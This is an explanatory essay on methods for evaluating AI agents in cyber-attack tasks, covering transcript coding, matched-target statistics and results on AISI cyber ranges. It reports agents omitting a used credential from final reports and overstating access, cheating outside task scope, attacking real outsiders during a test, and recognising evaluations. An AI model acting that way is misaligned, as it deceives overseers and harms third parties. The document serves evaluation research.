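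Counting an agent's different commands isn't enough to tell whether it revised its plan. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes an agent that was looking for the cause of a break-in at a customer of Wiz, a cloud security company. The investigators gave it three directories they had found on the affected server. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, trying several different kinds of web attack, and found nothing. Its commands were varied, but in every attack the agent relied on the same unquestioned assumption that the way in lay in those three directories.

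A human investigator then searched for other directories, found an exposed administration page and logged in with its default password in about five minutes. The time comparison is unfair to the agent because the human had just watched it fail and used a list of 350,000 possible paths, while the search that produced the agent's three directories had used about 60,000. Still, it is more useful here to code when an agent drops an assumption than when it changes a command.

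Coders also have to judge when a retry stops being reasonable. The earlier agent, which starts out 90% sure of a weakness, has a 45% chance of success on its first attempt and about a 10% chance on its sixth if the first five fail. If a scan that takes the same effort is more likely to advance the attack, a sixth attempt goes against the evidence. A search through a list of passwords is different, because each failure rules out a candidate. Coders should treat the whole search as one action and look at what the agent does when the list runs out.

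Run length is a poor substitute for this kind of coding. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 runs by software engineering agents, in which longer runs failed more often. Once the researchers controlled for task difficulty, longer runs failed less often.

### Agreement between coders, and the agent's own account

At least two people should separately code a sample of transcripts and mark where the surprise points occur before comparing results. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance.

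To continue the invented example, suppose two coders judge the 42 noticed surprises, each finds 30 revisions, and they agree on 36 cases. Then observed agreement (Pₒ) is 86%, agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 59%, and κ is 0.65. Depending on how the six disputed cases are resolved, the revision rate could be anywhere from 64% to 79%, so a ten-point difference between two agents might come entirely from how the coders classified the cases.

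Published studies tend to be weak here. Koyalwar used two methods to separate agents that lacked an ability from agents that had it but didn't show it in a particular run, and their dividing lines differed by a factor of about five. Koyalwar acknowledges the discrepancy and treats the question as unsettled.

Coders also have to decide how far to trust the agent's explanations. One of Koyalwar's agents named the right vulnerability and technique three times in 40 turns and did something else each time. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of agent failures in general, calls this action mismatch, meaning that an agent's actions contradict its own reasoning. An agent that writes "this route is closed, I should try another" and then sends the same request has noticed the problem but hasn't revised its plan. Coders who relied on its explanation would wrongly record a revision.

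Final reports are no more reliable. In another of Koyalwar's runs, the intended attack was already working by the sixth turn, but at the eleventh the agent found an exposed credential and used it to take the flag. Its report described an ordinary solution and didn't mention the credential. The reasoning of closed models is even harder to check because their developers release only a summary of it, and Koyalwar found that the summaries omitted most of what the audit needed. Stated reasons therefore help show what an agent expected, but the codes for revision and progress should be based on its actions and their results.

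### Do agents over-commit because they can't judge difficulty?

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for persistence. They listed 28 systems, found that ten met their criteria, and tested five with models ranging from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Flash. Two researchers then coded 200 failed runs and settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

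The researchers sorted the failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the agent reasons correctly about the attack but can't carry it out, because it lacks a tool, gets the syntax wrong or misreads the output. In a Type B failure, the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same session but loses track of what to do next. Type A made up 42% of failures and Type B 58%.

These shares depend heavily on the tasks. On short web challenges, 68% of failures were Type A, while on a network of five Windows machines, 79% were Type B. Premature commitment to a single route is only one part of Type B and accounted for 16% of all failures. Forgetting earlier findings accounted for 18%. The rest of Type B was split equally between poorly balancing scouting with attacking and failing to link successful steps together.

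Deng and colleagues argue that all of these have one root cause: agents can't tell whether a route needs three more steps or 30. They built a new system, PentestGPT v2, which calculates a difficulty index for each route:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of the remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open routes. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the fraction of the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) already in use, and S is the success rate on the route so far. The system drops a route if D stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

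On 13 practice machines, PentestGPT v2 changed routes after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. It also broke into more machines than any of the older systems. But it also had better tools and a separate memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty assessment. The researchers also tested the components by adding them in stages, but they added difficulty assessment together with a search tree that records untried routes. The pair raised success on the web challenges from 68% to 77%, and the record of untried routes might explain much of that gain.

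The paper also states that difficulty assessment cut the Type B failure rate from 58% to 27% and left Type A unchanged. The 58% was a share of all failures, with Type A making up the other 42%. Since 27% and 42% don't add up to 100%, the 27% must have a different base. The component tests don't break failures down by type, so the claim is hard to check.

The researchers came closer to a separate test when they tuned how heavily the agent penalized difficulty in choosing a route. With no penalty, the agent completed 68.4% of subtasks, compared with 73.8% at the setting they chose. Doubling the chosen penalty lowered completion to 69.8%, although the agent went back to earlier routes 51% of the time instead of 34%. The differences are small and come from the 30 runs used to tune the system, but they suggest that judging difficulty helps somewhat and that an agent can change routes too often.

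The word "can't" is also too strong. In a pilot study, GPT-4o's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, but their rank correlation with the true values was 0.71, so the model could tell longer routes from shorter ones fairly well when asked. A fairer conclusion is that the agents didn't use this ability until the software required it.

Two of the cases show that dropping a route quickly can help or hurt. On one machine, the original PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack password hashes it had obtained, using different word lists and rules. It never considered the actual way in, a flaw in how the site compared passwords. PentestGPT v2 moved on from the same dead end, with help from a documentation search that pointed to the flaw. On another machine, v2 gave up after three attempts on an undocumented protocol that was the way in, because its index couldn't distinguish a hopeless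 route from an unfamiliar one.

Evaluators should therefore count wrongly dropped routes as well as wasted attempts. In the tuning runs, allowing four attempts instead of three reduced wrongly dropped routes from 2.8% to 1.9% but raised the average number of wasted attempts from 4.1 to 5.8.

### Loops that come from the surrounding software

The software around a model can also cause repetition. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) compared three models used through a chat interface with three modular systems, AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal, which all ran on GPT-4. The study's models were already old when it appeared in September 2025. The table gives the reported failure reasons as percentages.

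| Failure reason | GPT-4 | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in a loop | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignored the right password-guessing strategy at first | 50 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Ignored hints about a method | 20 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Lost track of earlier findings | 5 | 18 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Misused a tool | 8 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
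| Wrong syntax | 8 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Commands that failed to run | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lacked permission | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Trouble with Windows directories or gaining privileges | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Rate limits | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Software conflicts | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

The column totals range from 75% to 251%. A total above 100% makes sense if a failure can have several causes, but a total of 75% doesn't if every failure has at least one, so it is unclear what the percentages are shares of.

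Still, only AutoAttacker has a figure above zero in the row for loops, even though three other systems used the same model. The loops probably came from the way its modules worked together. Huang and colleagues attribute 68% of looping and repetition to instructions with no clear stopping condition, 22% to modules that didn't share information, and 10% to a tendency to repeat safe steps. Adding a planning module that could change the plan after a partial failure raised AutoAttacker's completion of subtasks from 25.9% to 53.0%. GPT-4 in the chat interface had completed 72.7%.

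The other systems may still have repeated themselves despite their zeros. The coding rules classify redundant scans as losing track of earlier findings, and people stepped in during many of the runs, which may have cut some loops short. Unless all the models run in the same software, a comparison of their persistence may mostly measure differences in the software.

### Too much persistence and too little

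Wiz Research and Irregular sum up their results as "AI iterates; humans pivot." They built ten web challenges based on real incidents and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Each model solved the same nine.

The slogan fits the 500-call investigation better than it fits the challenges. One challenge had a folder left open to the public. Agents guessed folder names from short lists they had written themselves, and if the right name wasn't on the list, they moved on to more sophisticated attacks. Changing approach was a mistake, because a longer list would have found the folder. The one unsolved challenge required searching public code repositories for leaked passwords, which the agents never tried.

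When the researchers pointed the agents at the whole domain instead of a single site, the agents jumped between sites without following up promising leads. They found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. So the same models gave up too early in one setting and too late in another. The researchers suggest that in the investigation, the agents treated the starting information as a boundary. That could explain both failures, but so could having no good way to rank leads.

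Koyalwar's results, from 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, look quite different. Koyalwar read 54 failed runs by hand and found only one where the agent hadn't found the weakness. In 46, or 85%, the agent attacked the right weakness but couldn't finish. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because it encoded a single character wrongly. Another read the correct machine name in a settings file, then sent requests to the wrong machine 24 times in a row.

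In terms of surprise points, the encoding error is probably a failure at the last stage, since the plan was right. The wrong machine name is a failure to revise, and possibly to notice. Koyalwar counts both in the same category, so the 85% doesn't measure persistence. It does suggest that by 2026, these agents seldom failed on targets of this kind because they couldn't find the weakness. The contrast with the 2025 challenges may be due to newer models, but it may also be due to the targets, because the hardest Wiz and Irregular challenges hid the weakness somewhere the agents didn't look.

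### When the agent thinks it succeeded

An agent that mistakes a failure for a success doesn't retry, so its transcript reads smoothly and its share of repeated actions may be zero. It has still failed at the noticing stage, because it missed that the result contradicted the plan. This is perhaps the easiest failure for a coder to overlook.

In the four-step example, suppose the settings file contains a placeholder where the password should be. The agent records the placeholder as the password and moves on to the database, where the login fails. The surprise point is one step earlier, when the agent opened the file and its contents contradicted the plan. A careless coder would mark the failed login instead, and might even credit the agent for trying something else afterwards.

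Agents also misreport their results in real attacks. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to run most of an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the model regularly claimed access it didn't have and presented public information as a significant discovery, so the human operators had to check its results. Wiz Research and Irregular likewise observed that agents produce more false positives and exaggerate minor findings when there is no flag to confirm success. CTFs therefore hide some of this problem, at least at the final step.

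*From Assistant to Agent* (2026) found that agents still failed to verify success properly in 49.8% of failed runs. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 that also found agents taking plausible output as proof that an action had worked. The reviewers advise against letting one model both carry out an action and judge the result. Evaluators coding transcripts should likewise check claimed successes against the target's logs or a saved copy of its state, because the agent's account may contain the mistake they are looking for.

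### Do newer models still repeat themselves?

The findings on loops and over-commitment from Huang, Deng, Wiz and Irregular all concern models from 2025 or earlier, and they are largely out of date for newer models on old practice machines. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compared an older and a modern version of the same agent on machines including Bob and Tr0ll, names that also appear in Huang and colleagues' list. The older version failed all three of its runs on these two machines. In one, it spent about ten rounds guessing passwords for the same login service and repeated an analysis as if it had never done it. The modern version succeeded in every autonomous run that the researchers included in the comparison.

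That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether the modern agent replans. The machines are old and public, so the agent may have met few surprises. The researchers also looked for repetition only in failed runs, and the modern agent had no failed runs. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's most difficult range, but this result has the same limit. A win shows that the agent coped with what it met, but not how often its plan was wrong or how long it took to notice.

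Repetition is still common when agents fail. *From Assistant to Agent* found that agents repeated mistakes within a session in 66.7% of failed runs and drifted onto an unproductive line of attack in 56.0%. A run can have several labels, so the figures overlap. The study labelled only failures, so they also don't measure how often agents repeat themselves in general, since an agent may repeat a mistake many times and still find the flag.

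Surprise-point coding avoids this problem because it works just as well on successful runs, which will make up most of the evidence as agents solve more targets. It makes it easy to tell an agent that succeeds after 40 useless attempts from one that succeeds after two.

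## Scoring the loss between standard and altered targets

Transcripts show how an agent reacts when its plan fails, but people comparing agents usually also want to know how much less often an agent succeeds when the target is altered. To measure this, evaluators can give an agent the same tasks in standard and altered form and count the successes in each. Counting takes much less work than establishing that the difference is due to how the agent plans, and not to chance, a faulty target or a small budget.

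### Gap and retention

Each task pairs a standard target, which matches the documentation or write-up, with an altered target that deviates from it. The agent attempts both with the same tools, instructions and budget. The gap is the success rate on the standard targets minus the success rate on the altered ones. Retention is the share of tasks solved on the standard target that the agent also solves on the altered one.

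Suppose an agent attempts 40 matched tasks, with these invented results.

| | Solved when altered | Failed when altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in standard form | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Failed in standard form | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 21 | 19 | 40 |

The agent solved 75% of the standard targets and 52.5% of the altered ones, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. Of the 30 tasks it solved in standard form, it also solved 20 in altered form, so its retention is 67%.

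The gap estimates brittleness, p − p′, as long as every altered task is still solvable. But the same gap can mean different things for strong and weak agents. If one agent falls from 90% to 70% and another from 30% to 10%, both have a 20-point gap, but the first may have retained up to 78% of its successes and the second at most 33%. Retention ignores any task that the agent solved only when altered. Evaluators should publish all four counts so that readers can calculate both the gap and retention.

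### Could the gap be chance?

An agent's results vary from run to run, so it could lose ten tasks and gain one even if the alterations had no effect. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven, using only the 11 tasks on which the two forms gave different results. If the alterations had no effect, each of these tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of gains and losses, 12 contain ten or more losses, a probability of about 0.006. The two-sided test also counts sequences with ten or more gains, which doubles the probability to p = 0.012, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

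*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the one-sided version, without the doubling, to check whether a compressed model is worse than the original. That makes sense when only a loss matters, but altering the target can also raise success, as it apparently did in CTF-Dojo, so the two-sided version is safer here.

The two success rates aren't enough to run the test. If the agent had lost nine tasks and gained none, the gap would still be 22.5 points, but p would be 0.004. With 15 losses and six gains, the gap would be the same, but p would be 0.078.

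The gap also needs a confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating it from the difference on each task, because a task that is hard in one form is usually hard in the other. For the 40 invented tasks, this gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 37 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would widen it to about 2 to 43 points.

A high p-value doesn't show that an agent is robust. If the agent had lost three tasks and gained one, p would be 0.63, but the results would still be consistent with a true loss of about 15 points. Evaluators who want to claim that an agent loses nothing important should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then show that the interval excludes a loss that large.

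### Running the unaltered tasks again

The McNemar test allows for run-to-run variation by comparing losses with gains. Retention counts only losses, so it usually falls below 100% even when nothing has changed.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, altered or not. On 40 unaltered tasks, it solves about 32. If it attempts the same tasks again, it solves about 26 of those 32, so its retention is only 80%. It also solves about six tasks that it missed the first time, so its success rate stays at 80% and the gap averages zero. If the second run had used altered tasks, an evaluator might have blamed the alterations for the lost successes.

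Evaluators should run the unaltered tasks twice and calculate retention, the share of tasks solved in the first run that are solved again in the second. The success rate alone isn't enough to calculate this, because retention also depends on how the agent's chance of success varies between tasks. If pᵢ is the probability of solving task i, expected retention on a rerun is roughly the average of pᵢ² divided by the average of pᵢ. For an agent with a 75% success rate, expected retention is 75% if all tasks are equally hard for it, and 100% if it always solves three quarters of them and never solves the rest.

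In the invented example, retention was 67%. If rerunning the standard tasks gave 90% retention, chance would account for about three of the ten lost tasks, and at 75%, for seven or eight.

Rerunning a model can change individual results while barely affecting its average score. Kübler and colleagues repeated the same command with a small model on 25,282 questions. About 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by only 0.02 points.

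Agents have more opportunity to vary because each action affects what they see next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on 500 software repair tasks, running each set-up ten times. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. With five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

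In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and succeeded. Both runs used temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, so reruns are still necessary at that setting.

The standard, repeated and altered runs should be in random order. Otherwise, an outage or an unannounced model update might affect only the altered runs and look like brittleness.

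A script that only replays the write-up is also a useful control. It should solve every standard task and fail on every target altered to break the textbook sequence. If it solves one of those altered targets, the alteration didn't break the sequence, so an agent's success there isn't evidence of replanning.

### How many tasks and runs

In *SaaS-Bench* (*SaaS-Bench*, 2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Repeating runs reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. If the noise is the same in both forms, it is

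δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + 2σ²/K)/n)

where n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task in each form. The effect of the alteration varies from task to task with variance ω², and results on the same task vary from run to run with variance σ².

With Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for σ², a test with 40 tasks and one run per form can reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. Ten runs per form reduce this to about 17 points, and no number of runs can bring it below about 15. Detecting a smaller gap reliably would take more tasks. (An observed gap of 22.5 points could still be significant with this much variation, but a test of this size would miss a true gap of 22.5 points about 43% of the time.)

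With several runs, each task has a success rate in each form instead of a single pass or failure, so the simple McNemar test no longer applies. Kübler and colleagues offer a permutation test for these rates. The evaluator randomly swaps the standard and altered results within tasks many times, then counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. An alternative to retention is the average altered success rate divided by the average standard rate, which would be 70% in the example. This ratio should be close to 100% on a plain rerun, but it doesn't show which tasks the agent lost.

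These calculations treat tasks as independent, which is wrong when several come from the same challenge family. Suppose the 40 tasks are ten challenges with four altered versions each. An agent that misunderstands one challenge may fail all four versions. With m versions per challenge and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the interval for the gap widens from 8–37 points to about −1 to 46, and the gap is no longer statistically significant.

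The usual remedy is to resample whole families when calculating the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question and also compares two samples from the same model as a control. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired comparisons that groups repeated runs of the same task.

Some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, so it makes sense to stop early when the answer is clear. But an evaluator who checks the p-value after every batch and stops once it falls below 0.05 will too often find gaps that don't exist. With five evenly spaced checks, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al.) recommends sequential testing, which allows for repeated checks.

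AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, whichever conclusion it supports. On public benchmarks such as MATH, it cut the number of planned runs by 57–97%. Savings would probably be smaller for agent tests that start with only a few runs per task. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be what the evaluator needs to know about. In a matched test, the stopping rule should apply to the difference between the two success rates, which can be uncertain even when each rate is precise.

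### Is the altered task harder or impossible?

Even a statistically reliable gap can come from faults in the tasks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had legitimately solved. Only 78 had a working reference solution, no dominant technical faults and no strong evidence that agents could bypass the grader. The reference solution failed on 14 tasks, and for another 21 there wasn't enough evidence that any solution worked. Of the 78 that passed, 53 had only one recorded run of the reference solution. Evaluators should run the reference solution several times on each altered target, because one success could be luck.

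In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 combinations of model and harness the same 89 command-line tasks with and without strict limits on network access, files and privileges. The tasks were general computing work, not hacking. The limits reduced success by 7.1 to 18.3 points.

The researchers then replayed the reference solutions under the limits, and 50 still worked. They wrote new solutions that obeyed the limits for another 32 tasks. The remaining seven tasks had become impossible, and excluding them reduced the losses to between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

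Most of the remaining loss came from the 32 tasks whose original solution no longer worked. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, which were about as difficult without the limits, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be chance. We would expect this pattern if agents cope well with new conditions as long as the familiar method works but often fail to replace it when it doesn't. But the replacement solutions may also have needed more work, since successful runs on those 32 tasks used 70% more tokens than matching runs without the limits.

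A reference solution shows that the altered task can be solved, but not that it is as easy as the standard one. To compare difficulty, evaluators can have skilled people attempt both versions, with different people on each because solving one teaches them about the other. If their success rate falls as much as the agent's, the agent's drop is weak evidence of a problem specific to the agent. If they succeed as often on the altered version but take longer, the agent may only need a larger budget.

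### Budget, tools, refusals and suspicion

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that when a task takes skilled people twice as long, agents need roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. With a fixed token budget, an agent can therefore fail a task because it takes more work. This may have happened in the many Evolve-CTF runs that Honarvar and colleagues found had exhausted their budgets.

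Evaluators can test whether a limited budget caused the gap by raising the budget for both the standard and altered tasks until neither success rate is still rising. If the gap closes, the agent could solve the altered tasks but needed longer. If it remains, the original budget doesn't explain it.

Extra cost is worth reporting even when the success rate doesn't fall. In 100 runs per condition, one of Davidovich and colleagues' agents solved a task about 84% of the time with and without the limits, but the limits nearly tripled its median cost. Neither the gap nor retention includes such losses, but comparing costs on tasks the agent solved in both forms would reveal them.

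Broken tools can also make an altered target look harder. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues tested that the limits were active and that permitted actions still worked. They replaced runs that had technical faults until they had three valid runs per task, but never repeated a run that already had a score. Evaluators should use the same rules for standard and altered targets, or they may discard more failures from one than the other. They should also run the reference solution through the agent's own tools, which might reveal, for example, that a scanner doesn't work on the new port.

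Graders need checking as well. Some graders in *Permission Denied* required software to be in a particular folder, even though the task only required it to work. After the researchers corrected this on one task, the success rate under the limits rose from 0% to 80.6%.

Refusals can affect the gap if altered tasks look more like real attacks. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts at cyber tasks by nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, often by submitting an apology as the flag. Others stopped after a while and asked the user for help. A pass rate would count all of these attempts as ordinary failures.

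Refusals can also come from the model's provider. In *Permission Denied*, safety filters on the providers' servers affected 98 runs. When a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered a filter, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Opus 4.8 handled 29.9% of all requests meant for Fable 5. Evaluators should record which model replied and count refusals separately for the standard and altered targets. They should calculate the gap both with and without the refused runs, because removing those runs can also bias the comparison if the agent tends to refuse harder tasks.

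An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes agents that recognised they were being tested after processing about 30 million tokens and then searched online for the benchmark. Odd names or obvious decoys could make the altered target look more like a test than the standard one. Evaluators can count how often transcripts for each target mention a test, though an agent may suspect one without mentioning it. Telling the agent that it is taking part in an authorised exercise, whichever target it faces, would make its beliefs about being tested more similar across the two.

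Finally, some failures happen before the alteration matters. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) separates failures that occur before an agent can use the skill being tested from those that occur afterward. If the evaluator changes the third step and the agent fails at the first, the change probably didn't cause the failure. Surprise-point coding can identify these runs, and a rerun of the standard task shows how often the agent fails at the first step without the change.

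### Only solutions within scope count

An agent can also recover a flag from the testing software without breaking into the target. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) requires that success on a task correspond to having the capability being tested. A flag recovered this way doesn't meet that requirement.

AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

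Cheating could make an agent look less brittle than it is, because an agent whose usual route is closed has more reason to look for a shortcut. Suppose the agent went out of scope to solve the altered form of three of the 20 tasks it solved in both forms. Counting those three solutions as failures raises the gap from 22.5 to 30 points and lowers retention from 67% to 57%.

The rules should define the permitted systems and actions, not the expected sequence of steps, so that an unexpected attack on the right target still counts. Reviewers have to check the actions directly, since AISI found that when models were asked about their own cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

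AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a cyber test in which agents went outside the exercise and targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. Such mistakes are especially likely with altered targets, because an evaluator may change the target but keep the instructions written for the original. Evaluators should check each prompt against the finished target, and the prompt should state plainly which systems the agent may attack and that it must not contact outsiders.

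Some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, so better wording alone wouldn't have been enough. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It now plans to require a specific justification for such access and to monitor runs as they happen. In a matched test, evaluators can install the tools beforehand and cut off both the standard and altered targets from the internet, which protects outsiders and keeps the conditions equal.

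## Testing on whole networks, with and without a planted route

In a matched test, the evaluator decides where the target departs from the write-up, but an attack on a whole network can take dozens of steps, and the agent's expectations may fail at any of them. The agent also has to carry what it learns from machine to machine for hours, so a false belief about the first machine can waste work on the tenth.

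AISI has run a series of models on its cyber ranges and made the newer ranges harder. The first two, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, each have a planted route, so evaluators know the range is solvable and can give credit for each step. But every stage therefore has an opening, and an agent that works through the standard techniques has a fair chance of finding it. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, has no planted route, so there is no guarantee that an agent will find an opening at every stage.

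### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, the range with about 20 machines and 32 steps, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack involves scouting, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials, moving between machines, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The 32 steps form nine milestones.

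The agent was a simple ReAct agent, like the best attacker in NetSecGame, with a standard set of security tools. A long run produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so the software summarized earlier material as it went. Summarizing could itself cause repetition, because an agent may retry a failed attack if the summary leaves out the failure.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
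|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

The results at 10 million tokens come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The first complete runs came in April 2026, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The last two rows are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. With so few runs, this difference could easily be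 chance (p = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test, which compares success rates in small samples).

Step counts make partial runs look closer to success than they were. The best run in the seven-model comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (AISI has since raised its estimate to 20 hours). By the original estimate, the completed steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes.

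Averages can also hide how uneven the runs were. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, three of which were complete. The complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the improvement therefore came from the three complete runs. A bottleneck somewhere past the middle of the route could explain this, but the averages can't show what it was, or whether the agents that stopped there were trying new ideas or repeating old ones.

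### What a larger token budget buys

In the seven-model comparison, progress on the ranges rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget and showed no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. An operator can get this improvement without any particular skill by paying for a longer run.

For Opus 4.6, the two averages in the table give approximately

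steps = 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(T / 10 million)

where T is the token budget. Doubling the budget adds about 1.9 steps, wherever the agent starts. One more step therefore costs about 4.5 million extra tokens for an agent that has had 10 million, and 45 million for an agent that has had 100 million. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. Two points are far too few to trust a forecast that distant, but the calculation suggests that a bigger budget was not a practical substitute for a better model. Mythos Preview finished three runs with 100 million tokens.

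Later steps take more tokens, which could be because the work gets harder or because agents spend more and more of a long run repeating attempts that have already failed. Average progress rises steadily, so it can't be that every agent is stuck by 10 million tokens and gets nothing from the other 90 million. But some runs could still be making progress while others repeat failed attempts, because the average would rise in that case too.

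For the same reason, a comparison between models means little unless it states the token budget. Opus 4.6 gets less than a third of the way through the attack with 10 million tokens and halfway with 100 million. AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million, so even its complete runs don't show the most it could do on the range.

### Cooling Tower and where runs stalled

Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It involves both office computing and operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Public write-ups are probably scarcer for industrial equipment than for office networks, so this range might require more adaptation.

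The early results don't test that. The most recent models in the seven-model comparison averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish. AISI found that it had got stuck on the ordinary computing sections, so the result was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, making it the first model to finish both ranges.

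An evaluator can therefore misjudge which unfamiliar feature caused a stall. Suppose someone had built a second version of Cooling Tower with a rarer type of industrial controller and found that agents scored the same on both. The controller would appear to make no difference, even though no agent had reached it. On a long range, the evaluator can avoid this mistake by starting some runs partway along the planted route, with the earlier steps already done.

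### Zero Energy

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps worked on it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the company had also helped design the earlier ranges.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, network management and research. The protections included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection software on the machines.

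Each agent started on an attacking machine that could reach the network, with no login credentials or internet access. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research group's Windows systems and prove this by recovering a stored form of the main administrator's password. Grading is therefore as simple as in a CTF, although the attack is much longer.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
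|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

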